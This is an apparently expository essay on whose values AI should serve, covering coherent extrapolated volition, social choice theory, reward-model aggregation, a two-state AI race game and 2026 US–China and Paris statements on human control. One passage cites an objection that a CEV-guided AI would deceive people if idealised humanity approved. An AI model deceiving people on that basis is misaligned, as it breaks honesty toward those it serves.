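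A conflict sometimes disappears when the parties think harder about what they want. Suppose two countries claim an island, and on reflection one mainly wants the fishing and the other mainly wants access to its soldiers' graves. They can both have what they want. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, refining one's values can turn a conflict where one side's gain is the other's loss into one where both can gain. The theorems concern rational agents who can refine their values with reasonable effort. They don't guarantee a solution if, after much reflection, both countries still want the island because each considers it its own.

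### Coherent extrapolated volition

Perhaps all people would want the same things if they learned and thought enough. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky planned a superintelligence around this possibility. Such a system would be so powerful that its goals would decide humanity's future. Yudkowsky wanted it to work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that, rather than on its programmers' own morality.

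In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on A, yet what Yudkowsky calls his volition is for B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

The AI would extrapolate each person's volition by using a model of their mind to estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished they were, and had grown up further together with other people. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but tells himself it is because Steve is dangerous. If Fred also wants to become someone who would never kill out of hatred, his extrapolated volition is to leave Steve alone.

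These predictions would often be uncertain, and Yudkowsky wanted the AI to track three difficulties. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when he would want a banana only if he didn't have one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to Fred as he is now.

The AI would then look for coherence, meaning wishes that many people strongly share and few strongly oppose. Strength and clarity would count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of humanity might block a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky changed his mind about building these rules in while he was still writing, because he feared they would make the programmers' first design too hard to replace.

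The AI is not supposed to invent agreement where people's wishes don't converge. If the answer depends on choices humanity has yet to make, it leaves the options open. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, it suspends the task, calls a programmer or shuts down. The programmers could try a few variations, such as extrapolating further, and a "Last Judge" might check the result before the AI acted on it. But Yudkowsky accepted that the programmers might discover humanity doesn't want anything coherent.

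He had some reasons to expect agreement. Many disagreements rest on mistakes, or on impulses that people would rather not have. He also thought that wishes based on goodwill reinforce each other, while wishes based on hatred cancel out. Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes are of the first kind, and those of Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other are of the second. But goodwill can conflict too, since two missionaries of different religions may each sincerely want to save everyone's soul.

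### Doubts about convergence

Better information changes what people want as a means more easily than what they want for its own sake. Two voters who disagree about unemployment benefits may agree once they learn how benefits affect employment. But if one of them thinks that idle people deserve to be poor, whatever the consequences, that information won't change his mind. In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) concluded that the philosopher Michael Smith had not adequately justified his claim that we can be somewhat confident that fully rational people's desires would converge.

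Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome…*, reject what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence." They point out that some disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. Nobody has ever been in Yudkowsky's conditions, so this can't prove that people would still disagree under them, but it is the only kind of evidence available, and it doesn't favour convergence. Leibo and colleagues also think that standards for judging facts depend on culture, which is harder to accept, because an infection kills people whatever their culture's standards of evidence.

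Yudkowsky anticipated that people with opposed values would distrust each other's AI. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and are wise enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask themselves what they would advise an atheist who was building one. They can't persuade him to consult only Muslims, so they would advise him to extrapolate the wishes of the whole world, and they conclude that they should do the same. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) interprets this as a story in which both sides discover that they share one volition. But the two sides agree only on a procedure, and the programmers accept it because they expect everyone to end up embracing Islam. If the result is different, the programmers may want to switch the machine off.

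There may be no single answer even to what one person would want. Joe Carlsmith, who later wrote much of Claude's constitution with Askell, discusses this problem in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), and also the circularity of using one's values to decide which improved version of oneself to trust. A man who reads philosophy and then travels the world may end up with different convictions than if he had travelled first, and neither set is obviously his real one. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results for humanity, and he was content with any that gave people a good place to live. His view is sensible, but it means that there may be more than one answer to what humanity would want.

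Even if everyone's wishes did converge, what people want could still be bad for some of them. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that Yudkowsky's method is "volitional all the way down," so the AI would deceive people if an idealised humanity approved of a benevolent deception. Yudkowsky considered a worse case, in which 80 percent of humanity are selfish and vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights, because the programmers would then be deciding for everyone. But the 20 percent would still have interests, whatever the result of the vote. Six-month-old babies also have interests, though he noted that their minds may not be complex enough to want what adults would consider a rescue.

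### Goods that do not depend on agreement

Some philosophers define interests without referring to anyone's wishes. Derek Parfit called their views objective list theories, because they list things that are good for everyone, such as health and knowledge. If such a theory is true, there are facts about what is good for people even if no two people agree on them, just as the Earth had an age before anyone knew it. A dispute can have a right answer even if there is no authority to settle it.

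But a developer can aim at these goods only if somebody can identify them. That is fairly easy for health, since Iranian and Swedish doctors can agree that cholera is bad for a patient. It is much harder to say whether religious devotion is part of a good life, and an Iranian cleric and a Swedish psychologist might not agree on any test that could settle the question. A developer who sided with one of them would be doing what Wang calls ghostwriting.

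An objective list also doesn't determine how much of one good to trade for another. A city that accepts that privacy and safety are both good for people must still decide how much surveillance to accept to prevent one murder a year. Berlin described the competing values as "equally ultimate," not as matters of taste, so his argument applies to objective goods too. Two nations could recognise the same list and balance its items differently without either making a mistake. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which proposes human flourishing as a target for AI, accordingly does not assume that flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint.

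The idea of objective interests is also useful to a government that wants to ignore what its people want. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) proposes treating preferences as evidence but not as the final standard. That seems right, but it requires a government to take the evidence seriously. A government that censors, for example, should be able to explain why so many people try to evade the censorship.

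An incomplete list of human interests can still guide an AI system. A doctor doesn't need a full theory of the good life to know that arsenic is bad for her patients. The sceptics are right that nobody has a definite answer to every question about human interests, but a system can serve people's health with only the answers that bear on it.

### What makes a group an agent

The interests discussed so far belong to individual people, but humanity might also have interests as a group, as a company seems to. According to Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011), a group must have beliefs about the world and goals of its own to be an agent, and it must be able to act on those beliefs to pursue those goals with reasonable consistency. A company with a board and a budget usually meets these conditions, while a crowd at a bus stop doesn't, even though everyone in it wants a bus.

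Majority voting is not enough to make a group consistent. Suppose three councillors vote on whether their village should close its well:

| | Is the well contaminated? | Should the village close a contaminated well? | Should the village close this well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each councillor's opinions are consistent, but the council has decided that the well is contaminated, that the village should close contaminated wells, and that it should leave this one open. List and Pettit proved that other voting rules share this problem with majority voting. A rule will sometimes produce inconsistent results if it accepts any consistent opinions, treats the members equally, and settles every question in the same way from their votes on that question alone.

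A group that wants to be an agent therefore needs some way to correct itself. The council could vote only on the first two questions and accept what follows from the answers. It would then close the well, although two of its three members would rather keep it open. So List and Pettit think a group can have a view that is more than the sum of its members' views.

Most states meet List and Pettit's conditions. Courts and ministries reconcile one decision with another, and a new government usually honours treaties that an earlier one signed. So it makes sense to say that the Chinese state wants to govern Taiwan. But a goal is not necessarily an interest, and what keeps a state in existence may be bad for its people. The East German state built a wall to stop its citizens from leaving, and most of them probably gained when it ceased to exist in 1990. List and Pettit themselves think that the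 good of individuals is what ultimately matters.

Humanity does not meet the conditions, because it has no procedure for turning eight billion people's opinions into common beliefs and goals, and no organisation that could act on them. The United Nations comes closest, but its members are states, and any of five countries can veto the Security Council's important decisions. Schmitt and Wang are therefore right that humanity is not a single subject, so nobody can ask it what it wants and an AI system cannot take instructions from it.

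But people can have common interests without forming an agent. Left-handed people have no leader and no policy, but a manufacturer can still find out what kind of scissors would be good for them. In the same way, an AI system could serve an interest that every human has, even though humanity can't be its principal.

### Who may settle the remaining conflicts

Common interests don't help with a choice that benefits some people at others' expense. Großmann discusses one response, Gabriel and Keeling's proposal to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process. He finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that it replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process.

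The replacement may still be an improvement, because people who disagree about outcomes sometimes agree about procedures. As Leibo and colleagues point out, a person may accept a judge's ruling against him because he considers the process valid. But a state usually enforces a court's rulings, and no comparable authority has power over the United States and China.

Nations would also have to agree on who gets a vote. With one vote per person, India and China would have more than a third of the votes. With one vote per state, Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, would count as much as India. Wang's proposal faces the same difficulty. Eight billion people can't all take part in one deliberation, so someone would have to choose representatives, and the Chinese and American governments would probably choose them very differently. Nations would also need a rule for combining the votes, and the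 economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no such rule can meet every condition one might reasonably want.

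## Combining the rankings of different nations into one

Nations that disagree about what an AI system should value could still vote on it. They would need an aggregation rule, a procedure that combines the rankings of many people or nations into one. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of such rules, has some discouraging results, which also apply to how developers already combine their raters' choices.

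### Three nations and three goals

Suppose three nations, X, Y and Z, are building a shared chatbot. They must decide whether it should put privacy, free expression or public stability first when these goals conflict. For example, a user might want help writing an article that publishes a president's medical records, which show that he is dying. A chatbot that puts privacy first would decline to use the records, one that puts expression first would help write the article, and one that puts stability first would urge the user to wait until there is a successor.

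To keep the example simple, everyone within a nation has the same ranking, which is never true of real nations.

| Nation | Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 45% | Privacy | Expression | Stability |
| Y | 35% | Expression | Stability | Privacy |
| Z | 20% | Stability | Privacy | Expression |

If everybody votes on two goals at a time, privacy beats expression by 65 percent to 35, expression beats stability by 80 to 20, and stability beats privacy by 55 to 45. Whichever goal the chatbot puts first, most people would prefer a different one. Economists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who discovered the problem in the eighteenth century.

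The nations could hold two votes and drop the loser of the first, but then the order of the votes decides the winner. If they start with privacy against expression, stability wins the second vote. If they start with expression against stability, privacy wins the second vote, and if they start with stability against privacy, expression wins it. A chairman who knows the rankings can therefore choose the result by setting the order.

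They could instead use a version of the Borda count, giving each goal two points for every person who ranks it first, one for every person who ranks it second and none for every person who ranks it last. For every 100 people, expression gets 115 points, privacy 110 and stability 75, so expression wins. But the nations might reasonably drop stability, since it came last, and count again. Privacy then beats expression by 65 to 35.

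### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could avoid all such trouble. He set conditions that a good rule should meet, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) presents in their modern form:

- The rule works for any rankings that the voters might have.
- The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher too.
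- The collective order of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No voter is a dictator, meaning someone whose preferences always become the collective's.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all five conditions when there are more than two options.

Majority voting can produce a circle instead of a ranking. The points count always produces a ranking, but it violates Arrow's independence condition. That condition compares two sets of rankings of the same options, so dropping stability only suggests the violation. For a proper test, suppose people in Y swap stability and privacy, so that they now rank expression first, privacy second and stability last. Nobody has changed how they rank privacy against expression. But privacy now gets 145 points and expression still gets 115, so the collective order of those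 two has reversed.

It is debatable whether a good rule must satisfy independence. If people in Y rank privacy below both stability and expression, that may be a sign that they strongly dislike it, and the points count uses this information. Lehtinen argues in *A Welfarist Critique of Social Choice Theory* that Arrow's theorem has no far-reaching consequences for democracy if one of its conditions is unacceptable.

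But a rule that breaks independence can reward dishonesty. Z gets its last choice, expression, when everyone votes honestly. If people in Z pretended to rank privacy first and stability second, privacy would win with 130 points to 115, and Z would get its second choice instead. Any government that can estimate the others' votes could find this strategy.

The theorem also doesn't apply if the nations' rankings are similar enough in structure. Suppose they must decide whether the chatbot keeps its records for 0, 30 or 365 days. X wants 0, Y wants 365 and Z wants 30, and each prefers a number closer to its favourite. Then 30 days beats 0 by 55 to 45 and beats 365 by 65 to 35. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority preferences never form a cycle when the options lie on a line in this way. Privacy, expression and stability can't lie on such a line, because no nation would rank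 the middle goal last, and each of the three goals comes last in one nation's ranking.

Discussion may help people see a dispute as a choice between points on a single scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes experiments in which researchers recorded people's rankings before and after group deliberation. The results are consistent with this idea but don't settle it. They give some support to Wang's proposal to replace alignment with deliberation, since people who still disagree afterward may at least disagree in a way that a vote can resolve.

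### Counting people, states or stakes

The points count above gives every person equal weight. If each nation has one vote instead, every goal gets three points and the result is a tie. Majority votes between pairs of goals still form a cycle, with each goal losing to another by two nations to one.

Population doesn't affect the results of the majority votes because any two of the nations together have more than half of the people. But if X grew to 51 percent of the population, it would win every vote, and the collective ranking would always match X's. If we treat the nations as the voters, X would then be a dictator in Arrow's sense, even though every person had an equal vote.

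Y and Z each have a reason to defend a different method, and each could call its method democratic. Y's first choice wins under the points count by population. Z's first choice comes last under that count but ties when each nation gets one vote.

Another possibility is to weight votes by how much each voter stands to gain or lose. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, showed that such weights produce the greatest total benefit when there are two options. Suppose the choice is between privacy and expression, and each person in Y has twice as much at stake as anyone else. Y's 35 votes then count as 70 and outweigh the other 65. But someone has to measure the stakes, and Y's government has a reason to say its people's stakes are high.

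### Strength of preference

A ranking doesn't show how much more people value one thing than another. People in nation X who rank privacy first, expression second and stability third might think expression nearly as good as privacy, or hardly better than stability. Economists can measure this by offering gambles. For someone in X, they can set the value of privacy at 1 and the value of stability at 0. If he is equally happy with certain expression and with a gamble that gives a 90 percent chance of privacy and a 10 percent chance of stability, expression has a value of 0.9 for him.

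The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about combining such values. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use it to justify adding people's values together. The theorem assumes that individuals and the collective both choose consistently among gambles, according to the standard axioms of expected utility. It also assumes that the collective is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. The value of an option to the collective must then be a weighted sum,

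W(a) = w₁u₁(a) + w₂u₂(a) + … + wₙuₙ(a),

where a is the option, uᵢ(a) is its value to person i, and wᵢ is that person's weight.

With this extra information, the same three rankings can produce different winners. Suppose everyone's first choice is worth 1 to them, their second 0.5 and their last 0, and everyone has equal weight. For every 100 people, expression then totals 57.5, privacy 55 and stability 37.5. These totals are exactly half the earlier points, so counting points amounts to assuming that everyone's second choice lies halfway between their first and last, and that everyone cares equally. If expression is worth only 0.1 to people in X, its total falls to 39.5 and privacy wins.

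The result also depends on how one person's scale compares with another's. Suppose people in Z have just lived through a civil war, and the difference between their first and last choices matters three times as much to them as to people elsewhere. If every second choice is again worth 0.5, stability wins with 77.5, against 75 for privacy and 57.5 for expression.

Choices between gambles don't show whether people in Z care three times as much. Each person's choices only compare options for that person, and multiplying all his utilities by the same positive number doesn't change which gambles he prefers. Arrow thought that it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's. That seems too strong, since a nurse with one dose of morphine knows that a patient with a crushed leg needs it more than a patient with a bruise. But comparisons between nations are much harder to make.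 Governments have reasons to exaggerate, asking people how much they would pay favours richer nations, and there is no judge whom all the nations trust.

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, argued that how much the weights given to individuals' welfare rest on facts rather than value judgments depends on how much factual information we have about those individuals. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, so two nations could accept it and still disagree about how much each person's welfare should count.

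Many economists nevertheless think comparing people's welfare is worth the trouble. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider this richer information the most promising escape from Arrow's theorem. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, agrees with most theorists that social choice is, strictly speaking, possible without such comparisons, but defends a broader, revised version of the claim that they are necessary.

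### Reward models as aggregation rules

Developers already use an aggregation rule when they fit one reward model to the choices of many raters. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this rule amounts to a Borda count, meaning that the reward model ranks each answer by the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited ratings, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

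Suppose the raters come from X, Y and Z in proportion to population and compare the three answers about the president's medical records. The expression answer wins 35 percent of its comparisons with the privacy answer and 80 percent of those with the stability answer, an average of 57.5 percent. The privacy answer averages 55 percent and the stability answer 37.5 percent. The reward model therefore scores the expression answer highest, although 65 percent of raters prefer the privacy answer to it.

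The top two scores are only about 0.07 apart, but training the chatbot on them magnifies the difference, as in the earlier example of a 60/40 split among raters. If the starting model gives the three answers equally often and the penalty for drifting from it is the same as before, the trained chatbot gives the expression answer about 66 percent of the time and the privacy answer 33.5 percent. It gives the stability answer only 0.3 percent of the time, although one rater in five likes that answer best.

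The developer sets each nation's weight by choosing how many raters to hire from it. If it hired equal numbers from each nation, the three answers would get the same score. Training on those scores wouldn't favour any of them, so the chatbot would keep whatever tendency it had learned from the pretraining text and the example answers.

Small technical choices can also change the winner. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, explains that many developers first keep only the majority's choice for each pair of answers. The reward model then ranks answers by how many pairs they win. In the example, each answer wins one, so they tie even when the number of raters from each nation is proportional to its population.

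The reward model is also sensitive to near-duplicates, which language models often produce. If raters see two versions of the expression answer and like them equally, the privacy answer wins 58 percent of its comparisons on average and each expression answer wins 55 percent. Privacy now comes first, although nobody's opinion has changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but someone still has to decide how to measure resemblance.

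Choices between pairs also leave out how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American high school students about college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college, so training makes the chatbot mention them less. This is slightly more convenient for the richer students, but it means some poorer ones never learn how they could afford college. The researchers proved that even unlimited comparisons can't, in general, reveal which answer has the greatest average value to people. A small nation with an urgent need could lose out as the poorer students do.

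A reward model can contradict even a preference that all the raters share. This couldn't happen if the model could give each answer any score, but real reward models have to calculate scores from features of the text. For example, a model that used only length, with scores that always rose or always fell as length increased, could never rank a medium answer above both a short one and a long one, even if every rater did. Real reward models use far more features, but researchers have proved that similar failures can occur in more complicated models.

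*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) proposes a training method that penalises contradictions of unanimous or majority preferences. On one set of real ratings, it reduced the total number of these contradictions by about 16 percent. When majority preferences form a cycle, the method has to ignore at least one of them. In the example, ignoring any one majority produces a ranking identical to one nation's. Ignoring the narrowest majority, which prefers stability to privacy by 55 to 45, produces nation X's ranking.

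### Circles among many answers

No single set of scores can fit preferences that form a circle. To match the 65 percent of raters who prefer privacy to expression, the privacy answer must score about 0.62 points higher than the expression answer. To match the 80 percent who prefer expression to stability, the expression answer must score about 1.39 points higher than the stability answer. Privacy would then be about 2 points above stability, but 55 percent of raters prefer stability to privacy, so stability should be 0.2 points above privacy. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows the same problem with a similar example.

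Such circles may be very common when raters choose among many answers. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, studied raters who each rank n possible answers. With at least three raters, they proved that

P(at least one circle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability therefore approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. Dong and colleagues describe this as a result about a growing number of raters, but the theorem concerns a growing number of answers. With only three answers, there are six possible rankings, and about 6 percent of the ways to divide raters among them produce a circle.

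Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences. Their theorem assumes that each rater draws a ranking independently at random, with limits on how much more popular some answers can be than others. Real raters share languages, religions and newspapers, so their rankings are less random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even small systematic departures from pure chance can make circles much rarer. A circle among three wordings of the same apology also matters less than one among three policies on medical records. The theorem is good evidence that some circles exist among the enormous number of answers a chatbot could give, but weak evidence about how often nations' views on an important question form one.

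### Lotteries and limits on harm

Halpern and colleagues survey several alternatives to fitting one reward model. One is the maximal lottery, in which the chatbot chooses its answer at random, with probabilities set so that no other answer or mixture of answers would beat the lottery on average in a majority comparison. In the example, it gives the privacy answer 60 percent of the time, the stability answer 30 percent, and the expression answer, which won the points count, 10 percent. If one answer beats every other by majority, the lottery always chooses it.

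Developers can approximate such a lottery with Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that raters would prefer to a rival model's, without first scoring each answer. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, under a standard model of how raters choose, no other rule using only anonymous comparisons guarantees substantially higher average satisfaction in the worst case.

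A lottery seems a reasonable way to choose among styles of poetry. It is harder to defend for the president's records, because the chatbot could help one journalist and refuse another who asked the same question. It would also protect privacy poorly, since anyone could keep asking until the chatbot agreed to help.

The survey also describes ways to learn more from each rater. Under some assumptions, asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one reveals enough about the types of people in the population to pursue goals other than average satisfaction. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strong the preference is. Other researchers avoid a single ranking by training several reward models or adapting one to each user.

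Wojtowicz and colleagues show how developers could maximise total benefit while limiting the harm to any group. Suppose the chatbot can give different answers in different conversations, and each nation's first choice is worth 1, its second 0.5 and its last 0. Always giving the expression answer has the highest average value, 0.575, but is worth nothing to people in Z. If every nation must receive a value of at least 0.3, the best mixture gives the privacy answer in 60 percent of conversations and the expression answer in 40 percent, which lowers the average only to 0.56. The nations would still have to agree on the minimum and on how to compare one nation's scale with another's.

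Another 2026 review, An and Du's *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, is mostly a research agenda. Its 18 open problems include how to stop people from manipulating a learned voting rule and who should govern the goals used in alignment.

### What the theorems leave open

The political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion. One might similarly conclude that a shared AI system can't follow the will of several nations. The example supports part of this view, because the collective ranking of the three goals by X, Y and Z depends on the rule they use to combine their rankings. A developer who claimed to have found a collective ranking that didn't depend on a rule would be hiding a choice of rule.

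If the rankings in the table recorded the interests of people in each nation, meaning what is good for them, instead of their preferences, the majorities would still form the same cycle.

But Arrow's theorem limits rules that must work for every possible set of rankings, so it doesn't rule out an acceptable compromise in a particular case. Suppose the nations' diplomats propose that the chatbot should help the journalist report that the president can no longer govern, but leave out the medical details and suggest giving officials a day's notice. Each nation ranks this second, just behind its own favourite. The compromise then beats privacy by 55 to 45, expression by 65 to 35 and stability by 80 to 20. The original three options still form a circle, but this no longer matters because a majority prefers the compromise to each of them. No theorem guarantees that diplomats will find such an option.

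The theorems are consistent with nations agreeing on some comparisons. All three might prefer any of these answers to one that invents a diagnosis, and Arrow's conditions require the collective ranking to respect such a unanimous preference. The nations could adopt a rule that ranks one option above another only when all of them do. This rule never produces a circle, but it leaves many pairs unranked. It would reject the invented diagnosis and leave the choice among privacy, expression and stability open.

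Even unanimous preferences can rest on a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Similarly, two governments might both prefer an arms race to a treaty because each expects to win. They can't both be right, so their agreement is poor evidence that the race would be good for either.

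## Interests that rival nations share

Two governments that claim the same island can both need to avoid a nuclear war or an engineered plague. Developers in the two countries could therefore build AI systems that give different answers about who owns the island but both refuse to help anyone make a plague.

The common minimum is the set of conditions without which every party would be badly off. It limits what an AI system may do without determining whom it serves. A Chinese system could still serve Chinese principals, and an American system American ones, as long as both stayed within those limits.

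Rival nations' shared interests include only conditions that can hold for all of them at once. Two rivals may each need an army that can defeat the other's, but they cannot both have one. The set of shared interests also tends to shrink as more parties join, and it depends on who counts as a party. A government may need to silence its critics to stay in power, while the critics need to speak. Governments that compare their needs may therefore arrive at a different set of shared interests than the people they govern would.

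### Overlapping consensus and human rights

The American philosopher John Rawls worked on a similar problem within a single democracy. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he asked how citizens with different religions and philosophies could live under the same principles of justice for generations. He hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which each citizen accepts the principles for reasons that come from her own beliefs and doesn't have to accept anyone else's reasons. A Christian might support freedom of worship because she thinks God wants only sincere faith, while an atheist might support it because he doesn't trust the state to judge religions.

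Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, such as a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. Each state keeps the treaty because breaking it would do it too much harm, and each would break it if the balance of power shifted. A common minimum between China and the United States would start out as a modus vivendi, since it rests on what each side needs. It is therefore fragile wherever those needs can change, though neither state is likely to stop needing to avoid a nuclear war. Rawls also thought the parties to a modus vivendi could come to support it on principle. Catholics and Protestants in Europe first tolerated each other because neither could win, and many of their descendants came to think toleration was right.

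Human rights are the best-known candidate for something that all nations accept. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Its drafters included a Chinese diplomat, P. C. Chang, and a Lebanese philosopher, Charles Malik. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain said that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why they agreed.

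The United States and China share fewer commitments under binding human rights treaties than under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which isn't binding. The United States has ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, which protects free expression, but has only signed the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, which covers health and food. China has done the reverse. Both have ratified the conventions against torture and genocide. A minimum standard based on the treaties both have ratified would forbid an AI system to help a torturer, but it probably wouldn't require a chatbot to answer a question about Tiananmen Square.

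### Two states that restrain or race

A small game shows how two states can share an interest and remain opponents. Each state either restrains its military AI programme or races ahead without waiting for safety tests. The first number in each cell is state A's payoff, and the second is state B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If nations A and B both race, disaster leaves both with nothing. Every other outcome is better for both, so they share an interest in avoiding disaster. They rank the other three outcomes in opposite order, so their interests conflict over which of those should happen. If A races while B restrains itself, A gains one point and B loses two compared with joint restraint. An AI system that serves A faithfully will look for ways to bring about this outcome.

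Unlike the fishing companies, which each did better by overfishing whatever the other did, a state in this game does better by racing only if the other restrains. If A is certain that B will race, A does better to restrain and get 1 than to race and get 0. Each state's system therefore has a reason to convince the other side that its own state will race no matter what, perhaps by announcing that its data centres have orders nobody can cancel. If A's system convinces B, B restrains and A gets 4. But B's system has the same reason to do this, and if both states bind themselves to race, both get 0, the disaster that each expected the other to avoid by restraining.

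Suppose instead that neither state can convince the other, so each has to guess what the other will do. If B restrains with probability p, A expects 3p + (1 − p) points from restraining and 4p from racing. These are equal when p is one half, so the only equilibrium in which both states behave alike is one where each races half the time. Disaster then happens one time in four, and each state averages 2 points, although both could have had 3 by restraining.

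A treaty could secure the 3 points, but each side would be tempted to cheat and get 4. The victim's threat to race in reply isn't very convincing, because the victim would lose its last point by carrying it out. Sanctions work better. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, and other countries can then cut the cheat's payoff to 1, cheating is worth 4 − 3q on average. That is less than 3 once q is above one third, so inspections can remove the temptation even if they miss most cheats.

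The argument works only if both governments believe that a race would be a disaster and mean the same thing by "race." If A's leaders think that a race is safe and that they will win it, they will put a number much higher than 0 in the bottom right cell and see no shared interest.

### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and their governments described the talks on AI differently. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government published on its website, attributes only to Xi the view that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control." This attribution is probably deliberate, because the same article reports a joint agreement on an action plan for relations between the two countries. Trump's remarks in the article don't mention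 AI.

The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the major achievements of Trump's trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He said that "SI," short for superintelligence and the administration's preferred name for advanced AI, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*).

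Xi's statement covers all AI but commits nobody, while Bessent's reports a commitment but covers only military decisions. Bessent's wording also leaves a gap, since he wanted humans involved in "any" military decision but ruled out autonomy only for "major" actions. The two governments haven't settled on a name for the technology either. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that after an earlier summit in September, the White House announced that the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." Xinhua's English account still used the term "artificial intelligence" in November.

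"Human control" doesn't specify which humans are in control. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, both sides wanted humans to control Claude, but they disagreed about whether military officers should do so alone or within limits the company had set. A Chinese official who decides what a chatbot may tell students also exercises human control. Xi said in September that the two countries should keep human control over AI and make sure that it "serves human progress," according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). This goal doesn't narrow the question much, because the two governments have different ideas of progress.

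Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI rules out AI systems that no human controls. Neither president could want an armed machine that obeys nobody, so they share a real interest, even if it is a small one. To find out whether they agree on more than that, someone could put the same cases to both governments. These might include a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles because no sailor could react in time, or a flock of drones that an officer launches and that then choose their own targets for an hour. If the two governments gave the same verdicts on twenty such cases, they would agree on a rule as well as on the wording. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has so far explained how the military agreement will work.

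In an earlier and more precise statement, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This covers a single decision, and each state already has rules about who may make it, so there is little doubt about which humans are meant.

Agreement on a vague phrase can still be useful. A government that later gives a machine unrestricted control over a major attack will have to explain itself, and diplomats have wording to start from. After the September summit, the White House also announced an AI safety channel through which officials could work out what the phrase means. But the two presidents differ on whether they want binding rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. In the terms of the game,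 he may think restraint sacrifices more than the table assumes, or that the disaster is less likely.

### The Paris Call

On November 9, ten days before the Shenzhen talks, several governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by President Macron of France. The call is more specific than anything from Shenzhen. The signers name dangers they want to reduce, including cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons, and the loss of control over AI systems. The developers among them promise to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training, and to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk." The governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

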